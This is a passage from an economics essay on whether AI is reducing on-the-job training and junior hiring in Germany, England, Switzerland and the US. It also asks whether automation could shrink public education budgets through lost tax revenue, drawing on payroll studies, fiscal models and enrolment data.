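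The IAB links the decline to Germany's weak economy. Among firms entitled to train apprentices, 58% of those expecting more business trained them in 2025, compared with 54% of those expecting less. The German vocational training institute BIBB (2026) also links the state of the apprenticeship market to the difficult economy. The trade union IG Metall's *Ausbildungsbilanz 2025* (2026) reports that places in core industrial occupations fell by 8.6%, nearly twice the overall rate. German industry has been in crisis, and generative AI is better at office work than at industrial trades, so this pattern looks more like an effect of a recession than of AI.

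The economy may not be the whole explanation, however. The share of eligible firms that had signed or planned new contracts for 2025/26 fell by only 1 point among firms that expected business to shrink, but by 5 points among those that expected no change and 7 points among those that did not know what to expect. The IAB attributes this to stagnation and uncertainty. Uncertainty about AI could be part of it, but the IAB gives no separate figures for firms that use AI.

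Many German employers also say they cannot find suitable applicants. In DIHK's *Vocational Training Survey 2026* (2026), by the national chamber of commerce and industry, 29% of 14,058 firms offered fewer training places than the year before and 13% offered more. About four in ten firms with a poor business outlook had cut places, but so had 26% of those with a good one. One in four firms that cut places blamed a lack of suitable candidates, and one in five had had bad experiences with apprentices. In 2025, 49% of firms could not fill all their places, compared with 31% in 2015. The survey was online and voluntary, so firms with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

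Continuing training in Germany is also below its pre-pandemic level. The Hessian Ministry of Economics (2026) cites IAB figures showing that 45% of workplaces supported it in the first half of 2025, compared with 55% in 2019. AI is unlikely to have caused most of this decline. In Muehlemann's data, from a different survey, the share of firms supporting continuing training fell between 2019 and 2023 from 69% to 62% among firms without AI and from 75% to 70% among firms with it.

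In England, by contrast, apprenticeship starts have risen recently. The official statistics in *Apprenticeships* (2026) record 308,770 starts from August 2025 to April 2026, 8.7% more than in the same months a year earlier, though the figures are provisional. The rise follows a much larger fall, from around 500,000 starts a year between 2011 and 2017 to roughly 350,000 a year since, according to Full Fact's *Apprenticeship starts have risen—not fallen—under this government* (2026).

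The steep rise in apprenticeship starts in England was among people aged 25 and over, so it does not necessarily mean more openings for beginners. Starts rose slightly among those aged 19 to 24 and fell among those under 19. *Staying the course* (Huband-Thompson and Lillywhite, 2026) reports that people aged 25 or over already accounted for 51.3% of starts in 2024/25. Starts among 16- to 24-year-olds have fallen by 35% since 2017, when the government introduced a levy on large employers to pay for apprenticeships. Fewer than two-thirds of apprentices complete their programme. Growth has also been fastest in higher-level apprenticeships, while starts at the lowest level have fallen slightly. English employers may therefore be training more adults and fewer school-leavers.

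In Switzerland, where about two-thirds of pupils go into vocational training, the first sign of change came from learners. Daniel Goller and colleagues at the University of Bern analysed millions of searches on the country's main apprenticeship platform. Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation* reports that interest in office and commercial apprenticeships fell by 18% after the launch of ChatGPT, especially in those that need strong language and thinking skills. Interest in manual and routine occupations, which earlier research had rated as easy to automate, fell by only 3%. Goller's explanation is that teenagers see little point in spending three years learning a trade that AI might take over.

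A drop in learners' interest can reduce training even if employers still want apprentices. But searches don't measure applications, and the drop could have other explanations. Switzerland reformed its commercial apprenticeships in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and now requires apprentices to learn two foreign languages, which may have put some people off. The Swiss Commercial Employees Association says there is not yet enough evidence that AI changed young people's choices, though the official figures it relies on stop in 2022. A survey found that office apprenticeships became markedly less popular in 2024 for the first time in six years, but a political scientist who worked on it called the link with AI speculative. In Germany, young people's demand for apprenticeships rose in 2025 while employers offered fewer places.

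## Whether fewer junior jobs mean less training

Surveys of training budgets seldom record what new hires learn from colleagues, and counts of apprentices leave out ordinary junior jobs. A firm that stops hiring juniors can therefore end much of its on-the-job teaching while its training budget hardly changes.

A hypothetical firm with 90 experienced staff and 10 juniors spends €300 per person on courses, or €30,000 a year. Each junior also takes up five hours a week of a senior colleague's time. At €60 an hour over 45 weeks, that costs the firm €135,000 for all ten. If AI replaces the juniors, the course budget falls to €27,000, which is still €300 per employee. A survey of course spending per employee would show no change, although the firm's total spending on training has fallen from €165,000 to €27,000.

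Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, argues that this teaching was the main reason junior jobs existed. Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, points out that partners often had to redo first-year lawyers' documents, and senior doctors often had to retake patient histories taken by trainees. Firms accepted this because doing the work turned beginners into seniors, and the beginners' output helped offset the cost.

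But if juniors' work was worth as little as Harker suggests, AI that does it for almost nothing should barely change whether firms train them. Training should fall most where customers paid for beginners' work, as in Garicano's law firm, and least where seniors had to redo it.

Training can also shrink within jobs that remain, which counts of junior jobs would not show. Harker cites Matt Beane, a researcher who observed years before ChatGPT that surgical robots reduced trainee surgeons' operating time. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people. Staff had begun asking Claude questions before asking colleagues, and some reported fewer chances for mentoring.

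### American payroll records

The most detailed evidence on junior jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company that pays about one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP's records in their paper "Canaries in the Coal Mine", and they summarise its August 2026 revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and compared employment at each age in the more and less exposed groups.

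Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, which is the gap in the title. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other three groups, so it overstates how many jobs disappeared. In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

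Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and much less because more of them left. This matters for training because people who are never hired miss the on-the-job learning that someone who loses a job after three years has already had.

Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge available in textbooks and written procedures, but rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Firms therefore seem to want skills that take years of practice, while hiring fewer people who could begin to acquire them. The fall was sharpest where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers.

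So far, firms have mostly adjusted the number of jobs and changed base pay little. Becker's theory suggests that beginners could keep their training by accepting lower wages when their work became less valuable. Payroll records show little sign that this has happened, but they do not show whether beginners refused lower pay, could not afford to take it or were never offered it.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

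Harker doubts that AI started the decline. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, eight months before ChatGPT was released. The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet analysed 238 million postings and linked the fall to those rate increases. Many exposed jobs are in information, finance and professional services, which respond strongly to interest rates. Harker also cites the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, which found that unemployment rose at a similar pace among young people without degrees, whose jobs have little exposure to AI.

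Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the most exposed jobs are generally not the most sensitive to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The gap remained when they controlled for interest rates and remote work, and when they left out technology firms and computer occupations. A correction for overhiring after the pandemic does not fully explain the later fall, because by November 2022 the relative position of young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

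They also report facts that weaken the case that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results point the same way but depend more on the statistical method. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

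Other studies differ on when the hiring of young people in exposed jobs began to fall. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites researchers who found similar falls in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, which is early for AI to be the cause. TechInformed reports that in a study Anthropic published in March 2026, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations began to diverge from the rate in other occupations in 2024. The average fall since ChatGPT's release was 14% compared with 2022, a barely statistically significant result. The young people who did not start these jobs may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other work or gone back to college.

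Most plausibly, high interest rates and a weak market for graduates began the decline in junior hiring, and AI has since added to it by an amount nobody has measured well. The cause makes little difference to the training young people miss now, but it affects whether hiring will recover. Firms that stopped hiring because borrowing was expensive should start again when it becomes cheaper, but firms that gave the work to AI have no such reason to.

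### Britain, Switzerland and Germany

Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, surveyed 672 British firms in January and February 2026, most with fewer than 250 employees. Earlier research on larger firms, including a 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, counted a firm as an AI user if it employed specialists to install AI. Small firms seldom do, so Bharier and colleagues asked managers directly. Of the 298 firms that used only general AI tools such as ChatGPT, about 3% said AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, compared with about 20% of the 65 firms that had AI systems built for their own work.

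That is roughly 13 firms against 9, and the published comparison covers all staff, not juniors in particular. Among firms that planned to invest in AI training, 14% expected to cut staff, compared with 4% of firms with no such plans. Bharier and colleagues call this pattern "replace and train". A firm can therefore spend more on training while reducing the number of people who learn there, although a single survey cannot show whether one decision caused the other.

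The Swiss recruitment site Jobs.ch analysed 7.3 million job ads from 2019 to 2025. The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters* reports that there were just under a third fewer ads for people starting their careers in 2025 than the average for 2019 to 2022. The fall was steepest in fields exposed to AI, such as administration, banking, marketing and IT. The junior share of ads there fell by 16% and the senior share rose by 26%.

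These figures suggest that much of the fall in junior ads had little to do with a preference for experience. If junior ads in exposed fields fell by about a third while their share fell by only 16%, the total number of ads in those fields must have fallen by about a fifth. The senior share of that smaller total rose by 26%, so the number of senior ads hardly changed. Swiss employers were advertising less in general, which fits a cooling economy, and they made nearly all the cuts at junior level. Jobs.ch does not claim that AI alone is responsible.

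The German government was more reassuring in February 2026, when it told the Green parliamentary group, in reply to a question, that it had no empirical evidence of AI systematically making it harder to start a career. According to heise online's *Federal Government*, the labour ministry relied on IAB research that found no significant decline among young employees attributable to language models. The ministry blamed the stagnant economy and expected AI to change the tasks in entry-level jobs without removing the jobs. Unemployment among people under 30 in engineering and computer science had risen slightly more than average, which the ministry attributed to those fields' sensitivity to the business cycle.

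The German and Swiss findings may both be right, because employment changes more slowly than hiring. Suppose juniors stay in junior posts for three years and firms cut their intake by a third. After one year the number of juniors has fallen by only a ninth, which a study could easily miss, and it takes three years to fall by the full third. "No significant decline" could also mean a small decline. The ministry also cited the record share of apprentices whom firms kept on in 2024, but that share has since fallen.

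### What firms say they are doing

Payroll records show that firms hire fewer young people, but they don't show why. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. About two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. Neely (2026) writes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from companies that left posts empty when people resigned. Only two companies had laid people off because AI had eliminated their jobs, and ten had hired more, mainly to introduce the new tools.

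One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now ask AI to write the database queries that the analysts used to write. Neely points out that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing such queries and defending them. The company may lose little at first, since executives who rose through the business can often tell when an answer looks wrong, but their successors may not have had that practice.

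Another company introduced an AI system that checks documents against its approval rules, and planned to cut the number of reviewers it would hire the following year by more than 90%. Neely describes the cut as already made, but Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes it as a hope that was proving difficult to achieve. Managers wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many documents, but the reviewers did not want to. Some finished a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and the managers considered offering gift cards to speed up the reviews.

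A moderate gain in productivity can remove nearly all of a firm's hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 reviewers and expects its work to double. Without AI, it would have to hire 100 more. If AI lets each reviewer do twice as much, the firm doesn't need to hire or dismiss anyone. The whole adjustment falls on newcomers, and the effect is greatest in growing firms, which would otherwise have trained the most people.

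These interviews cannot show how common such decisions are. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic chose the companies for variety, and all of them were already paying for its product. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since a customer who says that AI has replaced new hires is good advertising. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), which covered an earlier Anthropic study, observed that the company gains from portraying its technology as revolutionary because that attracts users and investors. "Hiring less" also covers all grades, so some of the two-thirds may have cut senior posts or support staff.

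Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires as AI agents did more of the work. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. But a falling junior share is a poor measure of lost training in a company growing this fast. The whole company had tripled in size over the past year. If technical staff tripled too, a team of 100 with 21 juniors became a team of 300 with 42, so twice as many juniors were learning there, with more senior colleagues per junior to learn from.

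Some of the cuts also affect people outside the firm. Nine of the 58 companies had reduced outsourcing, and one finance company had dropped more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. If outsourcing companies respond by hiring fewer beginners, the lost training will appear in other countries' statistics.

### What happens to the missing juniors

Fewer junior jobs at large or AI-using firms could lead to three quite different results for training.

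The young people might find similar work at firms with weaker mentors, as Ide's model predicts. ADP's records are poorly suited to detecting this, because anyone who moves to a firm with another payroll provider drops out of the sample. Such moves could partly explain why the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, although the two sources differ mostly in education, health care and public administration. Small firms may take some of the displaced juniors. In the British survey, about 3.5% of firms using AI said that it did at least as many tasks as their people, and these firms tended to be small, growing and planning to hire. However, they may not have experienced staff with time to teach.

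The juniors whom firms still hire might learn faster. One law firm in the Anthropic interviews found that AI could write first drafts of some legal documents, which left its juniors without drafting practice. Its junior and senior lawyers now review and correct the AI's drafts together, so the juniors hear a senior's judgement on every document. This could train them better than drafting alone, though nobody has yet tested what these lawyers can do by themselves.

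*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a controlled experiment with 573 consultants. Some were given ChatGPT, and training in using it, for data science tasks outside their skills. They scored higher than the others on three tasks. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better than the others at answering technical questions. The experiment was short and nobody taught the consultants data science, so it is better evidence about learning from AI alone than about learning from AI alongside a good senior colleague.

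Employers increasingly expect beginners to arrive with more skills. Adams (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC of 2.4 million American entry-level jobs. The jobs most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills traditionally expected of senior staff, such as leadership. Employers can ask for a skill without teaching it, so this does not show that beginners are acquiring those skills sooner. Firms may simply want someone else to have paid for the training.

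Many of the people who would have been hired as juniors may never learn the occupation. Some would train for something else, which may be the better choice if AI goes on to match experts in the occupation they passed up. But fields that still need experts would later have too few.

Researchers cannot tell from hiring figures whether fewer junior jobs mean less training. They could tell from records that follow whole cohorts of young people from one employer to the next, especially if they also tested some of those people without AI.

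| Outcome for the missing juniors | Cohort's numbers in the occupation after five years | Their colleagues | Skill without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go to firms with weaker mentors | About the same as earlier cohorts | Fewer experienced people per junior | Lower |
| Firms train fewer people at a time, but faster | As many in senior posts as before | Similar or more experienced | Similar or higher |
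| They do not get trained | Fewer | Mostly in other occupations | Lower |

Records used to measure training must include the people firms turned away. Suppose firms used to hire 60 of every 100 graduates in a field, and 30 of them became seniors within five years. Now they hire the 40 most able, and 26 become seniors. The promotion rate has risen from 50% to 65%, so any firm looking at its own staff would conclude that its training had improved, even though the country has four fewer seniors. Pay would also be a misleading measure of training, because AI can raise the output of poorly trained people.

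Tax and social security records already track people across employers in many countries, and researchers can use them to see how many experienced colleagues a new hire has. A simpler check is to follow age groups in existing payroll data. Everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 was between 25 and 29 by June 2026. The employment gap should spread to older ages if those who missed a first job never catch up, and stay among the youngest if they do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no comparable gap among experienced workers so far, but the gap among the young has widened every year since 2022, and the cohorts with the largest gap will not reach 30 until after 2030.

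## Whether public education spending depends on the need for workers

Young people who cannot find a first job often stay in education longer, and governments pay for most of that education. AI could reduce this funding in two ways. A government might lose interest in educating people whose work it no longer needs, as in the intelligence curse argument. Or it might still want to educate them but be unable to afford it because automation has reduced its tax revenue.

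Evidence can help show whether public education spending depends more on a state's need for educated workers or on its ability to pay. If need matters more, education budgets should shrink where a state can do without educated workers, even if it is rich. If ability to pay matters more, budgets should shrink where automation has cut tax revenue, even if employers want more educated people than before.

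### Schools in places with more robots

Robots have already cut local jobs and wages in the United States. Spreen, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Industrial automation and local public goods*, found that state and local governments with greater exposure to automation collected less revenue per person and spent less. The cuts fell mainly on K-12 schools, mostly because states gave them less money, and pupils' test scores also fell.

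Biolsi, Craig and colleagues report in *Inequality in Public School Spending Across Space and Time* that state aid pays for about half of American school spending and generally depends on local incomes. This aid can cushion a town that loses its factory jobs while the rest of the state prospers. But a state with one struggling factory town often has several, which leaves it with less to give when more districts need help.

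A shortage of revenue explains these cuts better than a loss of interest in skilled people. Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023), in *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, estimate that four more Americans enrolled in college for every additional robot in their local labour market. Schools therefore lost money in the same kinds of places where more people were seeking education.

The fall in test scores is harder to interpret, because children whose parents lose their jobs may do worse even in a well-funded school. Local results may also exaggerate the national effect. A robot in one town's car plant cuts wages there, but the plant's owners and customers live elsewhere, and some of the gain raises tax revenue where they live. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2021), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, also found that places that adopted robots lost a sizeable share of their population as workers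 moved away. If the people who left earned more than those who stayed, revenue per person fell there, but the country did not lose their taxes.

### How automation changes a national budget

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, ask whether growth from AI would make it easier for EU governments to pay for schools, hospitals and other public services. They start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition. Every item in it is a share of value added, the total value that an economy produces, which is close to national income:

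deficit = spending on public services − taxes on labour − taxes on capital income − taxes on consumption − everything else

In symbols:

*b* = *E* − *tS* − *k*(1 − *S*) − *v*(1 − *E*) − *R*

Here *b* is the deficit before interest on public debt, *E* is spending on public services and *S* is the labour share. The tax rates on labour, capital income and private consumption are *t*, *k* and *v*. *R* stands for all other taxes, minus pensions, other cash benefits and any remaining spending. In the EU in 2023, *t* was 37.0%, *k* and *v* were both 19.6%, *S* was 51.9% and *E* was 18.3%. The three taxes therefore brought in about 45% of value added.

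If tax rates and *R* stay the same, the deficit changes only when *E* or *S* does:

change in *b* = (1 + *v*) × change in *E* − (*t* − *k*) × change in *S*

The last term is the tax revenue lost when income moves from workers to owners of capital. If the government taxes labour at 40% and capital at 20%, a 3-point fall in the labour share reduces revenue by 0.6% of national income (the 20-point gap in tax rates times the 3-point fall).

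To find out how *E* and *S* would change, Bastani and colleagues model the economy as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do, and treat AI as increasing the number that machines can do. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, initially saving 20% of the cost of each. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price, so they expand, and output rises by about 12%. Wages rise by 2.8% and capital income by 23%. The government collects more from both, but its revenue grows more slowly than the economy because most of the growth is in capital income, which it taxes lightly.

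The deficit then depends on how much the government spends on services. Bastani and colleagues compare a government that expands services as much as people want with one that keeps the number of school places and hospital treatments the same.

| EU, main scenario | Services follow demand | Services frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +12.3% | +14.0% |
| Quantity of public services | +11.3% | 0 |
| Effect of service spending on the deficit | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
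| Effect of income moving to capital | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

The deficit figures are in percentage points of value added. No schools close in either column. In the frozen case, private consumption grows by 17% while schools stay the same. Services could also grow by 7.3% without changing the deficit, though people would want more.

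A government could also raise taxes to pay for the larger services. By the same identity, it would have to raise the tax on capital income from 19.6% to about 21% to cover the extra 0.87 points, provided that owners did not move their capital abroad in response. In a scenario of this size, then, how much money the government has for these services is more a political choice than a necessity.

The cost varies a great deal between countries, mostly because the gap between their taxes on labour and on capital also varies. In Slovakia the gap is 29 points, and the deficit would rise by 1.43 points if services followed demand. In Luxembourg the gap is about 7 points, and the deficit would rise by 0.41 points.

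Pensions could also change the answer. The main scenario assumes that cash benefits, which are 17.6% of value added, grow as fast as the economy. If governments raised them only in line with wages, their share of value added would fall by about 1.5 percentage points, more than enough to cover the larger deficit. Schools would then compete for the money with pensioners, who, unlike schoolchildren, vote.

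The model treats education, health, defence and public administration as one service. An ageing electorate might want most of the growth to go to hospitals and care homes, so education could lose ground even if public services as a whole kept pace with demand. The EU projects that age-related spending will rise by 1.2% of GDP between 2022 and 2070. The deficit in the main scenario would be about two-thirds larger than that rise, and would come on top of it.

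Bastani and colleagues call their scenarios illustrations, not forecasts. They also assume that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work. Unemployment would reduce taxes on labour and raise spending on benefits, so the true cost could be higher.

The main scenario is also far milder than a world in which AI does nearly all work. It lowers the labour share by about 4.5 points, close to the fall of about 5 points in companies around the world between 1975 and 2012. If the EU's labour share fell from 52% to 10% and tax rates stayed the same, the identity implies a loss of tax revenue equal to about 7.3% of value added. That is two-fifths of what governments now spend on all the services in the model, and a small rise in the tax on capital would not cover it.

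### Baumol's cost disease

Rising wages elsewhere make teaching more expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, of whom 90 make goods and 10 teach. Each factory worker makes goods worth €40,000 a year, and everyone earns that much. Schools cost €400,000, a tenth of the total income of €4 million.

If each factory worker comes to produce twice as much and pay doubles everywhere, ten teachers who cost €400,000 will cost €800,000 for teaching the same classes. In 1967 Baumol expected such increases to push city budgets ever higher, because schools and hospitals can do little to raise productivity.

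But total income has also doubled, to €8 million, so a 10% income tax still pays for the schools, and everyone has twice as many goods. Baumol's cost disease makes schools look less affordable over time, but they remain affordable as long as wages rise with output.

Automation can break that link. If most of the growth goes to owners of capital, revenue from a tax that falls mainly on wages no longer keeps up. The figure for service spending in the first column of the table is small because wages rise by only 2.8%, which raises the cost of providing a unit of public services by 1.5%. The cost disease therefore adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit, and nearly all of the rest comes from the shift in income towards capital.

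Bastani and colleagues also model a case in which firms cannot obtain more capital, which may describe the first years of a boom. Displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks, and wages fall by 9 to 10%. The deficit still rises by 0.47 points if services follow demand, but teaching costs less because teachers have fewer well-paid alternatives.

### Oil money and the motive to educate

Oil states are the usual evidence on whether governments fund education because they need workers, since many have plenty of money and little need for their people's work. Cockx and Francken (2016) compared 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that those more dependent on natural resources spent less on education relative to GDP, which is the direction the intelligence curse argument would predict.

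However, education spending can fall as a share of GDP without any cut. If a country with an income of 100 spends 5 on schools, the share is 5%. If an oil boom then raises its income to 125 and school spending stays the same, the share falls to 4%. Similarly, when governments freeze services in the EU model, spending on them falls by about 2 percentage points of value added, even though every pupil still has a place.

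Spending per pupil can mislead in the opposite direction because of Baumol's cost disease. If teachers' pay rises by 20% and spending per pupil by 10%, the budget has grown but buys less teaching. Anyone looking for early signs that AI is weakening governments' commitment to schools should therefore also count teachers per pupil, or compare school budgets with teachers' pay.

Resource wealth can also harm education even if rulers still care about schooling. *Natural Resources and Education* (2025), a review of this research, describes several ways this can happen. One is Dutch disease, in which resource exports push up a country's currency and wages until its other exporters cannot compete. Where those exporters employed skilled people, families have less reason to keep their children in school. Another is rent seeking, in which people compete for a share of the resource money instead of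 producing something. Resource wealth may also weaken democracy, the rule of law and trust. The review finds cross-country evidence linking natural resources to education but concludes only that education "may suffer".

The evidence is weaker for the wider claim that natural resources slow economic growth. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2016) found weak support for it in a meta-analysis of 605 estimates from 43 studies. This does not settle whether resource-rich states neglect schools, since a country can grow quickly on oil while educating its people badly. But it is a reason not to treat the resource curse as a general law that must also apply to AI.

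The comparison with oil also fails because states tax oil in their own territory, whereas most countries would use AI that foreign companies own. Bastani and colleagues model a case in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds in the EU. If countries tax capital income where its owners live, the EU's deficit rises by 2.9 points of value added, whether or not governments freeze services. If they tax it where firms use the capital, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 when governments freeze them.

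Unlike an oil state, a country that imports its AI would still depend on taxes from its own people. Its government would therefore have a reason to educate them as long as education raised their pay, but it would have less money to do so. The intelligence curse, in which the state has money and no use for its citizens' skills, is a danger mainly for the few countries that are home to AI companies or manage to tax them.

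### What voters learn from past spending

Voters could make up for a government's weak motive to fund education, but their support for such spending partly depends on what they have seen government do. Lastra-Anadón, Scheve and Stasavage (2020), in *Learning to Love Government?*, studied American counties from 1990 to 2019, when computers were taking over routine work. For each county, they added up the non-tuition revenue of colleges within 50 kilometres, excluding large research universities. In 2000, this came to $868 per resident in the typical county.

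Counties with more routine jobs coped better where college spending had been high in 1990. In counties with no college spending, a routine share of employment 3.3 percentage points higher was associated with a fall of about 0.2 points per decade in the share of adults with jobs. In the counties with the most spending, it was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points. Lastra-Anadón and colleagues used the routine share of jobs in 1950 to predict the share in 1990, because later local events cannot have influenced the 1950 figure. High college spending could still reflect other advantages, such as a local tradition of good government.

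They then examined six surveys of Californians between 2007 and 2017, which asked whether the state gave its public colleges enough money. Exposure to automation raised support for more funding where past spending was high and lowered it where past spending was low. By their estimates, an extra 3.3 points of routine work was associated with about 0.8 points more support in a county with past spending of $868 per resident, and about 1.3 points less in a county with $20. These effects were small compared with that of being a Republican, which lowered support by almost 10 points. The results rest on only 18 local labour markets, so a few unusual places could have shaped them.

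One explanation is that people learn from what happens around them. In places that invested in colleges, residents saw graduates do well when routine jobs disappeared. In places that invested little, residents never found out whether more spending would have helped. If this is right, past investment makes future investment more likely, and two places can come to invest different amounts even though education would be equally valuable in both.

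The same mechanism could turn voters against education. If AI took over the work that graduates do, voters would see graduates struggle, and those in the places that had spent the most on education would notice soonest. Opinion may already be moving that way for other reasons. Between 2007 and 2018, the share of Californians who thought a college education was necessary for success at work fell from 68% to 49%.

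American spending on higher education does not closely follow employers' needs. After inflation, it has been flat since about 2005, although graduates' advantage in pay and employment grew over that period. Governments may also be slow to cut spending if skilled workers become less valuable.

### What students do when jobs disappear

The number of places colleges need depends on student demand, which automation has so far tended to increase. The extra students in Di Giacomo and Lerch's study went mainly to community colleges, which offer two-year courses close to home, and graduates moved towards applied subjects. In an earlier version of the study, which Di Giacomo and Lerch summarised on a London School of Economics blog, one person enrolled for every three workers robots displaced, and higher pay for graduates was an important reason.

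The published study instead attributes enrolment mainly to the lower cost of studying, since people had fewer good jobs to give up. Suppose a two-year course costs €4,000 in fees and raises earnings by €2,000 a year for 20 years, or €40,000 in all. Someone who could earn €20,000 a year without the course gives up €40,000 in wages to take it, so it costs €44,000 in total and is not worth taking. If automation reduces those wages to €15,000 a year, the total cost falls to €34,000 and the course becomes worthwhile, even though the qualification is worth no more than before.

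AI could raise enrolment while lowering the value of education. Young people who cannot find junior jobs may go to college because they have no better option. A government might take the strong demand for places as proof that its spending was worthwhile. It would also have to pay for those places while its revenue from taxes on wages was falling.

In Norway, better prospects for graduates seem to have mattered more. *The Decline of Routine Tasks, Education Investments, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Bennett, Liu and Salvanes, 2023) followed people born between 1987 and 1997 in 160 local labour markets. Where national changes eliminated more routine jobs, fewer pupils dropped out of high school, fewer trained for manual trades and more went to college. Pupils with low grades and those whose parents had little education changed their plans most. High-achieving pupils were going to college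 anyway, but some switched to science and engineering.

Norway's students were moving from work that machines could do to work that they could not. Over 70% of those who went to college ended up in jobs with little routine work. AI may leave them without such an obvious alternative. A researcher who studies how AI affects different subjects told Education Next, an American education journal, that it can do much of what college courses teach, especially in data analysis and writing.

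Early US figures show students changing subject more than giving up on college. A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) found that enrolment in computer science and computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year. Enrolment in healthcare and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Loizos (2026) reports that computer science enrolment at the University of California fell by 6%, while college enrolment nationally rose by 2%. The only campus where it did not fall was San Diego, which had just introduced a degree in AI.

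Students may be reacting to news about the job market more than to AI itself. EIG, an American think tank, points out that more students are choosing engineering, even though it is also among the subjects most exposed to AI. The previous fall in computer science enrolment at the University of California followed the collapse of internet companies around 2000, and enrolment later recovered.

The prospect of further training also affects young people's career choices. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zoellner (2026), in *Generative AI and Career Choices*, asked more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents aged about 15 to choose between hypothetical occupations that differed in their use of generative AI, their risk of automation and their opportunities for further training. Most disliked working with AI, and girls disliked it more than boys did. The adolescents accepted moderate use if it did not make the job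 easier to automate, and they were more positive about AI when the occupation offered continuing education. Although the choices were hypothetical, they suggest that employers who cut training could also lose applicants.

### Whether cheaper teaching could replace spending

If AI made teaching cheaper, a smaller budget could buy the same education. Schools are an obvious place to look for savings because they spend most of their money on staff. Agrawal and Fox (2026) conclude in *The Smarter State?* that how much American state and local governments can save with AI depends critically on labour-intensive services such as K-12 education.

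AI's effect on public finances depends heavily on how schools use it. In Bastani and colleagues' model, AI that makes teachers more productive, for example by helping them prepare lessons, lowers the cost of public services and reduces the deficit. AI that takes over tasks from public employees can increase it. If services follow demand and private firms automate another 5% of their tasks, the EU's deficit rises by 0.83 points when public services automate none of their tasks and by 0.92 points when they automate just as much. The extra automation makes the economy grow faster, which leads people to want more services, but all the extra income goes to capital, which governments tax more lightly than labour.

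When a single school replaces a teacher with software, the government can also save less than the school does. Suppose the software costs €40,000, the teacher cost €50,000, and the teacher finds no other work. At the EU's average tax rates, the government got back €18,500 of the teacher's pay, so the teacher cost it €31,500. If the €40,000 is all taxable income for the software's owners, the government gets back about €7,800, so the software costs it €32,200. The government therefore saves nothing, even though the school spends 20% less. If the owners pay their taxes in another country, the government is €8,500 worse off than it was with the teacher.

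Cheaper teaching also has to work, and three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 had very different results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there usually gain in a year. That would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. But Google was testing its own product, and the strongest pupils gained most.

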